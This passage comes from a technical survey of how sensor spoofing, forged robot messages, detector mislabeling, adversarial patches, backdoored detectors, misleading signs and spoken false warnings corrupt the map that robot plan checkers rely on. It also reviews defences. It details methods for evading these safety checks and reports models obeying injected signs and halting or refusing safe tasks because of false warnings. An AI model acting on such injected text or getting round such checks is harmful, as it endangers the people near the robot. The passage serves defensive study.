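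For example, the lobby might end and the hallway begin 6 metres along a straight line through the office. The robot is at 5 metres and detects the person 3 metres ahead, at 8 metres, in the hallway. If the robot's position estimate is 3 metres too far back, the software puts the robot at 2 metres and the person at 5 metres, in the lobby. The distance measurement and the label are both correct, but the checker now bans the lobby and approves the plan through the hallway. An error of 3 metres in the other direction would put the person at 11 metres. If the hallway extends that far, the checker still bans it and rejects the plan.

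An error in the robot's heading misplaces distant objects more than near ones. If the heading is wrong by 10 degrees, an object 12 metres away appears about 2.1 metres from its true position.

Many robots estimate their position by scan matching, in which software compares the latest LiDAR scan with earlier scans or a stored map and finds the movement that aligns them best. When the software also builds the map as it goes, this is called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). An attacker who changes enough points in the scan can make a false movement look like the best match.

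*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2025) tested spoofing attacks outdoors on a ground vehicle that relied on LiDAR alone. Removing returns caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres across three localization algorithms, and adding false returns caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. In simulation, adding returns had been more effective. The paper attributes the reversal to the physical spoofing equipment, which could insert points into only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 vertical layers.

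The size of the error depended heavily on where the attack removed returns. In simulation, removing them at randomly chosen places caused an average error of 1.1 metres. Choosing the place by analysing which points the scan matching most depended on raised the average to 14.1 metres.

Open areas, where the useful landmarks were all in one direction, were the most vulnerable. When buildings surrounded the vehicle, enough undisturbed points usually remained for the algorithms to find the correct match. An office should be safer for the same reason, because it has walls on every side.

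A later attack by members of the same group weakens that argument. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used false surfaces that moved between scans, which made the matching error build up. They counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. In simulations on a university campus, the attack succeeded 87.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the older method of adding a stationary false wall.

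They then recorded data indoors with a LiDAR and an inertial sensor on a rig resembling a small mobile robot. The attack succeeded in nearly 100% of runs with all three algorithms they tested. This is the most relevant localization result for an office robot, but it is narrower than the percentage suggests. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times on each recording with different random starting conditions, so the runs were not 100 separate physical attacks. The rig wasn't driving itself, and an error of 3 metres in any direction counted as a success, although only some directions would put a person in the wrong room.

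Two of the three algorithms already combined LiDAR with inertial data, and this did not protect them. Using the inertial data as a separate check worked much better. Nagata and colleagues calculate the robot's motion once from the LiDAR and once from inertial sensors, which a false point cloud can't affect. They then compute

D = w<sub>1</sub>E<sub>orientation</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>E<sub>speed</sub>,

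where the two E terms measure disagreement about direction and speed, and the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> set how much each counts. If D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR position and relies on inertial data until the attack ends. It then restarts the localization software.

In simulation on two test routes, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system detected 97% of the spoofing errors. The first figure depends on how common attacks were in the test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in a building where attacks are rare. The weights were also hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. Inertial position estimates drift, so they can replace LiDAR only for a short time. A plan checker could still use the alarm to refuse new plans until the robot's position is reliable again.

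### Readings forged inside the robot's software

An attacker who can reach a robot's internal messages can forge sensor readings without deceiving a sensor. Many robots use ROS 2, software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages on named channels. By default, ROS 2 does not check who sent a message, so any program with access to the network can publish false LiDAR readings, and the programs that use those readings will accept them.

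Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested what a language model does with such readings. Software divided the area around a simulated robot into eight sectors and described in words whether each was clear or blocked. It then put this description into the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any request. With accurate data, the model moved the robot forward. Dorzhiev replaced the readings with three false patterns and ran each 30 times:

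| What the false readings showed | What the model chose |
|---|---|
| An obstacle directly ahead | Turn left, 30 of 30 |
| Obstacles on every side | Stop, 30 of 30 |
| A clear path ahead and obstacles everywhere else | Stop, 30 of 30 |

All 90 runs produced the action the attacker wanted. Dorzhiev notes that this was expected, because nothing in the system compared the readings with earlier ones or with another sensor. The experiment used one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and no live sensor or physical robot. It also tested only invented obstacles. The equivalent error for a plan checker is refusing a safe plan. Testing whether a checker would approve an unsafe plan would require removing a real obstacle or person from the readings.

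The attack is still relevant to RoboGuard because the false LiDAR description went straight into the system prompt. This bypassed the filter Dorzhiev had built to catch malicious instructions in text from the robot's camera and microphone. RoboGuard's shielded model also receives the map directly, so forged readings could influence its formulas in the same way.

Someone with this level of access to the robot's messages could also command the wheels directly. Dorzhiev argues that forging the readings is harder to detect because the model itself issues the harmful command, and the robot's logs show sensor data that appear to justify it. A monitor that only allows movements approved by the model would let the command through.

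Message authentication blocks forged messages. The sending program uses a secret key to attach a code to each message, and the receiver uses the code to check who sent the message and whether anyone changed it on the way. ROS 2 has an optional security system that does this. When it is switched on, an unauthorised program can't publish LiDAR readings.

Authentication protects a message only after the sender has signed it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested forged telemetry, the robot's reports about its own state, on a real robot arm with this security system running. The forged telemetry passed each of four statistical checks in 87% to 100% of trials. The paper recommends that a trusted component in the sensor sign each measurement as it is taken, so that software that handles the data later cannot forge a measurement or replay an old one.

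Even that would not help if the sensor's own reading were false. A LiDAR aimed at a mirror would attach a valid signature to its false reading. Some newer LiDARs put an identifying pattern in their light pulses and reject light without it. This can stop an attacker's laser, and Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that it could limit their indoor attack. A mirror, however, returns the sensor's own light with the correct pattern. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a moving mirror against a car LiDAR with this protection and caused position errors of up to 6.03 metres.

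| Source of the false data | Identifying pattern in the light | Signature on the message |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's laser | Can reject it | No help |
| Mirror | No help | No help |
| Forged message | No help | Blocks it if signing comes before the forgery |

A plan checker has a further problem because it reads map entries rather than raw measurements. Detection, fusion and localization software produces an entry such as "person in hallway", and a signature on the original LiDAR points doesn't show that those programs processed them correctly. The mapping software could sign its entries too, but that signature would only prove which program wrote them. If the robot had misjudged its position, the map could place the person in the lobby even though every signature was valid.

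## Wrong object labels and rules written in terms of labels

A map can put every object in the right place and still cause a false approval if it mislabels one. Suppose a knife is on the office kitchen counter, and the designer's rule is "keep blades away from people". If the map labels the knife as a spatula, the checker will let the robot carry it into the hallway where the person is standing, even if the LiDAR readings, the robot's position and every signature are correct.

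Many robots get these names from an object detector. Older "closed-set" detectors recognise only the classes their developers chose before training. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever objects are named in a piece of text, so a designer can supply a list such as "person, knife, spatula" for a particular building and change it without retraining the model. This is convenient for robots in unfamiliar places, but the map then depends on which words are on the list.

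### How a detector chooses a name

*InterHier* (2026) describes a common design with two stages. The detector proposes regions of the image that might contain an object and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A text encoder turns each candidate name into a vector of the same length, often after putting it in a phrase such as "a photo of a knife", as in *Unveiling the Unknown* (2026). Training has taught both parts to produce similar vectors for pictures and words that match. The detector then scores each pairing by cosine similarity,

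cos(z, t) = (z · t) / (|z| |t|),

where z is the region's vector and t is the name's. The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector gives the region the name with the highest score, and the mapping software usually discards any name that scores below a threshold.

Grounding DINO, a widely used detector, varies this scheme by blending image and text information before comparing them, but its confidence in a name still comes from a similarity score, as Raj and Arora (2025) explain in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*.

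A small example shows how a name can go wrong. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough here. Let "knife" have the vector (1, 0) and "spatula" the vector (0.6, 0.8), and let the threshold be 0.85. Three views of the same knife could give these results:

| View of the knife | Region's vector | Score for "knife" | Score for "spatula" | Entry in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | Knife |
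| Glare on the blade | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.80 | 0.00 | None |
| Blade half hidden | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.96 | Spatula |

All these vectors have length 1, so each score is a sum of products. In the clear view, "spatula" scores 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80.

"Knife" scores 0.80 in both failures, but lowering the threshold to 0.75 would fix only the one caused by glare, because "spatula" would still score higher for the half-hidden blade. The software could keep every name above the threshold instead of only the best one, so that the map listed the object as both a knife and a spatula. However, a real spatula that produced the same vector would then also count as a knife, and the checker would stop the robot from carrying it past anyone.

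### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold means fewer missing objects and more phantom ones. If the score p were the true probability that an object is a knife, the right threshold would follow from the costs. Let M be the cost of missing a knife and F the cost of listing one that isn't there. Listing the object is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which gives

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a real knife is 99 times as bad as listing one that isn't there, the software should list an object as a knife whenever there is at least a 1% chance that it is one.

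Detector scores are not true probabilities, though. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) shows an image in which the detector OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for the queries "person" and "human", but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, the person would be in the map under the first query and missing under the second. The words mean the same thing, so the two scores can't both be the probability that someone is there.

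Scores also differ between models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses the conventional thresholds of 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. A designer who replaces the detector therefore has to choose the threshold again, and may need a separate one for each hazardous object. Statistical calibration can help by replacing a single label with a set of plausible ones.

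### What happens to the rule

If the robot has a `pickup` function and the map is correct, RoboGuard's shielded model could turn the rule about blades into

G (pickup(knife) → G ¬goto(hallway)),

which means that once the robot has picked up the knife, it never goes to the hallway. (A fuller version would lift the ban after the robot put the knife down.) If the map lists a spatula instead, there is no `pickup(knife)` statement for a formula to use. The planner proposes `pickup(spatula)`, no formula restricts it, and the robot picks up the knife because the position was right.

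The same weakness affects checks on the robot's movements. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter that corrects a robot arm's motion as it moves. Their software gives each object the closest name from a fixed list, ScanNet200, and a language model uses those names to list what would be unsafe. If the arm is holding a cup of water and there is a laptop on the table, the model marks the space above the laptop as forbidden and specifies that the arm must move cautiously near it and keep the cup upright. A control method with a mathematical guarantee then keeps the arm out of the forbidden space. But if the software named the laptop a tray, the language model would probably not forbid that space, and the guarantee would then not cover it.

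In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize the filter because a model that reasons only over labels can't use information the labels leave out.

### Missing words, ambiguous categories and ordinary mistakes

A detector's list of object names may lack the right one. If the list contains "knife" but not "box cutter", a detector with a threshold may not report the box cutter at all. A system that always picks the closest name, like the one Brunke and colleagues built, will call it something else. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) argues that designers can't write precise safety rules in advance for homes and warehouses, because robots will encounter situations that nobody foresaw. Lists of object names have the same problem, because robots will also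 encounter objects that nobody thought to list.

Some newer detectors can work without a list of object names. *YOLOE-26* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026) describes a successor to the fast detector YOLO-World with a mode that first looks for regions resembling an object of any kind, then compares them with a large built-in vocabulary. This should leave fewer objects unlabeled, but a region that scores too low in the first step gets no label, and the second step can only choose words in the vocabulary.

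In other cases, the label is accurate but doesn't settle whether the rule applies. A hammer is a tool on a workbench but could be a weapon in an argument. A rule against carrying weapons past people leaves the shielded model to classify the hammer as one or the other, and a better detector would still only report a hammer. An accurate label can also omit the property that matters. One test task used by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues was putting a metal cup in a microwave, where the label "cup" would be correct but would omit the metal that makes the task dangerous.

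Ordinary recognition errors are also common. Liang and colleagues tested detectors on 999 street images from the self-driving car company Waymo, each showing one person. Without any attack, Grounding DINO located the person in about 90% of the images and YOLO-World in 75%. Both scored at least 96% on everyday photographs, so an indoor robot with a clear view might miss fewer people.

The words used to describe an object to a detector also affect these errors. Thakur and Singhal gave four open-vocabulary detectors several equivalent wordings for each of 30 kinds of object. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it makes false detections. For Grounding DINO, the best and worst wordings differed by an average of 23.4 points on one image collection and 29.9 on another. For OWLv2, a later version of OWL-ViT, the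 gap was about 5 points on both.

Some gaps involved objects that matter for safety. "Person" was among Grounding DINO's five most sensitive categories on the first collection, with a gap of at least 37 points, and OWL-ViT had a gap of 47.1 points for "kettle" on the second. A designer should therefore test the exact words in the detector's list, because a published accuracy figure for the model may come from different words. The researchers used a threshold close to zero, so the gaps don't measure the share of people or kettles that a robot would miss.

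### Patches and textures

An attacker can cause a wrong label with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to change a detector's scores. Ordinary written words in the scene can also change a label. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a physical patch changed the top label for a bicycle from "bicycle" (score 0.95) to "motorbike" (score 0.36). The map would list a motorbike if the score threshold were 0.3, but would omit the object if it were 0.5. The detector was a closed-set YOLO model, and the attack needed only its output scores.

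Liang and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, testing eleven models. They computed a separate patch for each model and superimposed it on images of people. To avoid counting failures caused only by covering part of the person, they used only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. An attack succeeded if none of the model's boxes overlapped the person enough. The table shows six of the models. The last three are small vision-language models, which describe an object's position in text.

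| Model | Success on everyday photographs | Share with no box at all | Success on street images | Share with no box at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9% | 29.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

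The three closed-set detectors failed on 61.9% to 78.3% of the everyday photographs. Neither newer designs nor vision-language models were reliably safer, and failure rates varied more within each group than between groups. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest failure rate in the table, at 9.2%, but rewording the request raised it to 42.7%.

Liang and colleagues consider a box in the wrong place more dangerous than no box, because the rest of the system can detect when a model returns nothing. That is reasonable if the system already has information that someone is there. A plan checker usually doesn't, so it won't apply the ban if the box is missing. In the office, a misplaced box might be less harmful than a missing one, because the rule applies if the map shows a person anywhere in the hallway.

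These percentages are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in an office. The researchers had full access to each model and added the patches digitally, so no camera had to photograph a printed pattern under real lighting. They also tested only whether patches could hide people, not whether they could make a knife look like a spatula. But an attacker may not need to know which detector a robot uses. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xue (2026) computed patches against several detectors at once so that they would also work on unfamiliar ones, and tested them both digitally and in the real world.

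Solid objects can carry such patterns too. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a small textured sphere in view of two models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. The sphere cut the models' average task success by 31% to 40% in simulation, and the attack also worked on a real two-armed robot. The attack disrupted the robots' actions rather than the labels in a map, so it is only indirect evidence about plan checkers.

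### Detectors with a hidden trigger

A patch attack exploits weaknesses that a model already has, whereas a backdoor attack adds one during training. The backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Raj and Arora produced the first such attack on open-vocabulary detectors. In their scenario, a customer pays another company to adapt Grounding DINO to a few hundred of the customer's images. The company uses prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra vectors without changing the original model, and hides the backdoor in those vectors.

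On a collection of vehicle images, the detector gave 79% of the objects with the trigger the attacker's chosen label, "bus". Across six collections, the rate ranged from 75% to 100%, and for another detector, GLIP, it ranged from 84% to 100%. Raj and Arora also trained versions that made objects disappear, which met their standard for success on five of the six collections but barely worked on drone images. As in the patch comparison, the researchers added the triggers digitally.

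Testing the detector on normal images would not have exposed the backdoor, and a buyer comparing it with the original Grounding DINO would have preferred the tampered model. It scored higher on clean vehicle images (64.9 versus 61.5) because the tuning had also taught it the customer's task.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to write rules about physical properties instead of names. "Never carry anything sharp past a person" covers knives, box cutters and broken glass without listing them. The robot must then determine which objects are sharp. If software infers sharpness from the label, a knife mislabeled as a spatula will count as blunt. Asking the detector for "sharp object" may not work well either. When Thakur and Singhal replaced specific names with broader ones, OWLv2's score on the first collection fell from 78.7 to 29.9. Much of that drop may come from the scoring, which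 counted a correctly detected bus as an error if the word was "vehicle" and the target was a bicycle. Descriptions such as "the knife without a cover" are also difficult. According to its documentation, *SAM 3* (2025), Meta's model for outlining objects named in text, doesn't support complex queries of this kind.

A robot can measure some properties directly. A thermal camera can detect a hot pan, and force sensors in the robot's arm can weigh an object once the arm lifts it. Sharpness is harder to measure safely, so the robot usually has to infer it from an image.

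To test how much the image helps, Sosa Guzmán and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a fixed set of functions for reporting hazards, such as one that forbids moving one object above another. In simulation, the robot completed 81.4% of tasks without entering a hazardous area, compared with 34.5% when the model had only a text description of the scene. Some of the text-only failures occurred because the model couldn't name the object it was supposed to move.

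The text description mostly made the model too cautious. With the description but no reporting functions, the model refused 83 of 93 tasks that the robot could have done safely with care. With the image but no functions, it still refused 78, and with both the image and the functions it refused none. Every version refused all 96 tasks that were dangerous however the robot moved. The full system still depends on names, because SAM 3 has to find the objects that GPT-4o mentions. A stronger model could reduce the remaining errors. In a preliminary comparison using the functions, GPT-6 missed 3.8% of hazards, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4o, but cost 4.4 times as much.

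Asking the detector for the same object in several ways is simpler. If the map lists a person whenever either "person" or "human" passes the threshold, the person at the food truck stays on the map. Thakur and Singhal combined the wordings by agreement, which raised Grounding DINO's average precision by 5.0 points on the second image collection but lowered OWLv2's by 2.4. Each extra wording also requires another run of the detector. Against the backdoor, changing "bus" to "buses" reduced the attack's success only from 79% to 71%, while "a bus" reduced it to 4%. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could overcome rewording by training on several wordings.

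A stricter rule could treat unknown objects as hazardous by forbidding the robot to carry anything past people unless the object's label in the map is on an approved list. A box cutter that the detector can't name would then cause a refusal instead of a false approval. But harmless objects would cause refusals too. If a kitchen contains 40 harmless objects and the detector fails to name 10% of them, the robot can't carry four of them past people. The rule also wouldn't catch confident mistakes, such as the half-hidden knife that the detector labeled a spatula with a score of 0.96.

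Patch detection looks for the attacker's pattern and covers or removes it before the image reaches the model. Raj and Arora tried an existing method called PAD on a version of their backdoor. The attack's success rate rose from 48% to 50%, because PAD often covered part of the real object instead of the trigger.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had more success protecting a model that controls a robot arm in simulation. Under one attack, the robot completed no tasks without a defence, 40.8% with a faster version of PAD and 52.9% with the paper's method. The method took an average of 549 milliseconds per control step. That is slow for controlling an arm but might be acceptable for a plan checker, which could examine the images before the robot starts moving. However, the method relies on the control model's responses to edited images, so someone would have to adapt it for an object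 detector.

The last option is to limit the robot's motion in ways that don't depend on labels, for example by capping its speed or keeping it a minimum distance from everything. Mislabeling a knife as a spatula doesn't defeat such a limit, but the limit treats knives and spatulas the same way. Kim, Chen and colleagues note in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) that physical safety filters can't infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous. When Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested ordinary obstacle avoidance, the robot completed 90% of the simulated tasks, but only 51.7% without entering a hazardous area. It succeeded every time at moving raw steak to a cutting board, but always carried the steak through the area where dripping was a hazard.

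A designer could set the distance limit as though every object were a knife, but then the robot could never hand anyone a cup. A speed limit would interfere less with the robot's work and would make many accidents less severe. A distance limit that ignores labels would also need accurate distance measurements, so an attacker could still defeat it by hiding a person from the LiDAR.

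## Signs and words that misdescribe the scene

An attacker can get a false name into the map with ordinary written words instead of a computed pattern. Researchers call this a typographic attack. If someone stuck a paper label reading "spatula" on the office knife, the mapping software might list the knife as a spatula.

Words in a scene can also state something false, such as that everyone in the hallway has trained to work beside robots, or they can order the robot to do something. False names and false statements can corrupt the map. An order goes to the planner instead, and a checker with an accurate map may still reject the resulting plan.

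### Why image models treat words as evidence

Many systems that name objects build on CLIP, a 2021 model with an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained the two together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors. Nothing in this training separates what an object looks like from the words visible in the picture. If a photograph shows a shop with "bakery" over the door and the caption also contains "bakery", reading the sign is a good way to match them.

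In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named (recounted in Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026, *Not What You Asked For*).

The two-number vectors for "knife" (1, 0) and "spatula" (0.6, 0.8) can illustrate this. Suppose the knife's appearance contributes an amount a in the direction of "knife", and the label contributes an amount b in the direction of "spatula":

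z = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8).

"Spatula" then gets the higher score whenever b is greater than a. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, "spatula" scores 0.93 and "knife" scores 0.85. Real encoders are more complicated, but they also build their output by adding contributions from many parts.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP models that contribute information about written words. They trained simple classifiers on the intermediate results of five models. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

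Much of this information came through a few attention heads, small units that each select parts of the image and pass information from them onward. The researchers ended up selecting 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about 10% in any model. The written word had less influence on the answer when they turned these heads' attention away from the picture and more when they turned it towards the picture, which is good evidence that the heads cause the effect.

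The heads seem to respond to how writing looks rather than what it means. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads by their response to text. In the smallest model, scrambled characters gave almost the same ranking as real words.

### How often the written word wins

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurement of this effect. Nine people photographed 1,162 scenes, each with an object and a sticky note carrying an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word for every photograph. Across 99 image-text models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the writing covered.

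Results varied widely between models. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%, while a model trained on a differently filtered collection of images still scored 92%. Training data affected the results, but model size had no noticeable effect. Larger notes also caused more errors.

The test may overstate the danger to a robot, because the written word was always one of the two possible answers. A detector searching for "person, knife, spatula" can't list a taxi, even if the knife has a note with "taxi" written on it. An attacker would need a word on the detector's list, or one close to a word on it, although a guess such as "cup" would often work in a kitchen.

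Chat models that accept images also varied widely. A small LLaVA model lost 59 points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 and GPT-4o lost less than 3. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the smaller losses mainly to larger language models, which can partly make up for a weak image encoder. But a 90-billion-parameter Llama model lost 28 points, twice as many as a LLaVA model with 34 billion.

Measurements from November 2026 show that CLIP encoders remain vulnerable when they have more names to choose from. Liu and colleagues tested five of them on RTA-100, a set of typographic attack images covering 100 categories, and average accuracy was 55.1%. Newer chat models can read text in images, but not always as people do. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) showed six such models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, images in which sharp lettering overlapped soft,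 shaded lettering. People read the shaded text correctly 96% of the time at normal resolution, and no model exceeded 1%. The researchers didn't test whether false words changed the models' judgement of a scene, but their result suggests that someone inspecting a room could read a different message from the one the robot reads.

### Making the classifier ignore words

Three defences are meant to stop a written word in an image from changing how a model labels an object. One switches off the model's text-reading attention heads. Another, Defense-Prefix, puts a trained piece of text before every candidate name and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The third finds writing in the image and blurs it before classification.

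Liu and colleagues compared the first two approaches, along with their own method of finding the heads, which needs few or no labelled images. The figures are the average accuracy of five CLIP models on ordinary photographs and on two sets of attack images:

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
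| Heads chosen by Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Heads chosen by Liu and colleagues' text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% |

All the defences help and do little harm to ordinary recognition, but even with the best one, 29% of answers on RTA-100 are wrong. Some of those errors would probably occur even if the images contained no writing.

Blurring the text is simpler than switching off the heads and worked slightly better in the one direct comparison. On photographs with words added digitally, Hufe and colleagues measured accuracies of 47% to 62% without a defence, 67% to 79% with the heads switched off, and 69% to 81% with the text blurred. Blurring was more accurate for all five model sizes and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 0.3 points. However, it requires running a text detector on every image, and any writing the detector misses stays in the picture.

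Hufe and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to their defence. They considered this infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients, the usual mathematical guide for improving an attack, to choose words. But an attacker can try many signs and keep the ones that work, so accuracy against a determined attacker may be lower than reported.

Switching off the heads makes the models worse at reading, which is a more serious drawback for robots. Accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 points, and the researchers advise against using the modified models where reading matters. A robot needs to read warnings such as "wet floor" and "high voltage". Sometimes it also can't identify an object without reading the label. If one of two identical white bottles contains bleach and the other water, a classifier that ignores the labels can't tell them apart.

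Blurring has an advantage here because the software can keep the original image. It can send a copy with the text blurred to the classifier and the original to a separate program that reads signs. Switching off heads in CLIP may not protect a chat model. The method protects CLIP's summary of the whole image, but many chat models also use the encoder's output for individual parts of the image, which can still contain the words.

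### False statements and orders

A false statement can enter the map even if every object has the right name. A notice on the hallway wall could produce the false "trained staff" note that triggers the rule's exception, if the model behind RoboGuard's `inspect` function repeated the notice as a fact about the person standing there.

If the notice instead orders the robot to enter, the planner may obey and propose `goto(hallway)`. The map still lists an untrained person there, so the formula is still G ¬goto(hallway) and the checker rejects the plan. But the checker only rejects plans that break a rule, so it would allow an order that merely wasted the robot's time. And if the mapping software copies the wording of signs into the map, the order also reaches the shielded model that writes the formulas.

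Early research on misleading text mostly placed words across the middle or in the margins of digital images. In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose wording and blend it naturally into each scene. They then tried printed versions. In a preliminary test, false words misled a LLaVA model most often when they were relevant to both the question and the scene.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of attack to vehicles. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, a drone searched for a police car among other cars. The driving task used street photographs in which the wrong action, such as moving forward while pedestrians crossed, could cause a collision. The researchers also tested a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path.

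An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table shows success rates on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, for GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B:

| Task | Answer that counted as success | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Land on the crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
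| Aerial tracking | Identify the wrong car as the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | Take the attacker's chosen action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle | Proceed despite the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8–92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1–54.3% |

On the images used to design the signs, the highest attack success rates were 72.8% for landing and 81.8% for driving. For tracking, the paper's introduction gives 95.5%, but its detailed results give 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. InternVL's results require the most caution because it often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present.

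These rates count wrong answers, not accidents. For the real vehicle, the researchers scored the model's commands on photographs from the robot's camera. But they ran the landing task as a complete simulated flight, with debris instead of people on the dangerous roof. The drone chose the clear roof in every run without the sign, but went to the dangerous one in 92% of runs with it.

Burbano and colleagues describe no plan checker in any of these systems, and a checker would have helped more in some than in others. In the tracking task, the sign caused a car to be misidentified. A checker with a rule against following private cars would have approved the pursuit, because the map would have listed the car as a police car. In the landing task, the sign described the crowded roof as safe. If the detector still reported the people there, a rule against landing near people would have stopped the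 drone. A rule against landing on "unsafe" roofs would have been weaker, because the shielded model might have accepted the sign as evidence of safety.

The driving signs were closer to orders, and a checker with an accurate list of pedestrians and obstacles could have blocked them. But the models did not separate orders from facts. GPT-4o identified a risk that the real vehicle would hit something if it moved forward, yet still output an instruction to proceed, with the explanation that the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". In the landing simulation, it even treated the lack of a sign as a reason against choosing the clear roof. If a mapping program stored conclusions like these, an order could become a false fact in the map.

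GPT-4o lost less than 3 points in SCAM, yet CHAI's signs fooled it most of the time. In SCAM, the model only had to name an object, and the note was irrelevant. In CHAI, the words were relevant to the decision, and the researchers had searched for signs that worked. With plain black-and-white lettering, the success rate against GPT-4o fell to 25.5% for landing but was still 86.5% for tracking. Reading text well can also make a model more vulnerable. The signs transferred to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages may differ for current models.

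### False alarms in sound

Spoken words can also corrupt a robot's picture of its surroundings. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested short, plausible safety warnings on four models controlling a simulated household robot. They added each warning to the transcript of what the robot's microphone supposedly recorded, so they did not test loudspeakers or speech recognition.

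The models halted the robot in 45% to 84% of trials that used the five most effective phrases and no protective instructions. Warnings that the camera could contradict stopped it much less often. Across all conditions tested, a reported floor spill stopped the robot 2.4% of the time, compared with 10.9% for a reported fault inside a motor.

Several different warnings halted the robot more often than one repeated warning. Three different phrases did so in 79% to 98% of trials, while the same phrase used three times did so in 29% to 80%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That would be sensible if the warnings came from different people or sensors, but here one attacker could have supplied them all.

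The experiment had no separate plan checker. In a system with one, the equivalent error would be a false refusal. For example, the mapping software might record a reported gas leak in the hallway, and the checker would then ban the robot from going there.

The researchers tried to solve the problem by instructing the model. Telling it to obey only registered voices reduced the average halting rate from 67.6% to 57.8%. The small effect is unsurprising because a written transcript contains no voice to check. Telling it to compare warnings with the camera image reduced the average to 30.6%, but raised InternVL's rate from 45% to 71%.

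Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average to 11.7%, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One of them, Qwen3-VL, also kept interrupting its work to acknowledge the warnings, so the attack still disrupted 98% of its trials.

### Recording where words came from

A map could store words without having them treated as fact by tagging each one as "seen in the scene" or "heard nearby". The software in the household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu studied did not record where labels came from. With tags, the map could list a knife as identified by its shape and store the word "spatula" separately as writing on a label.

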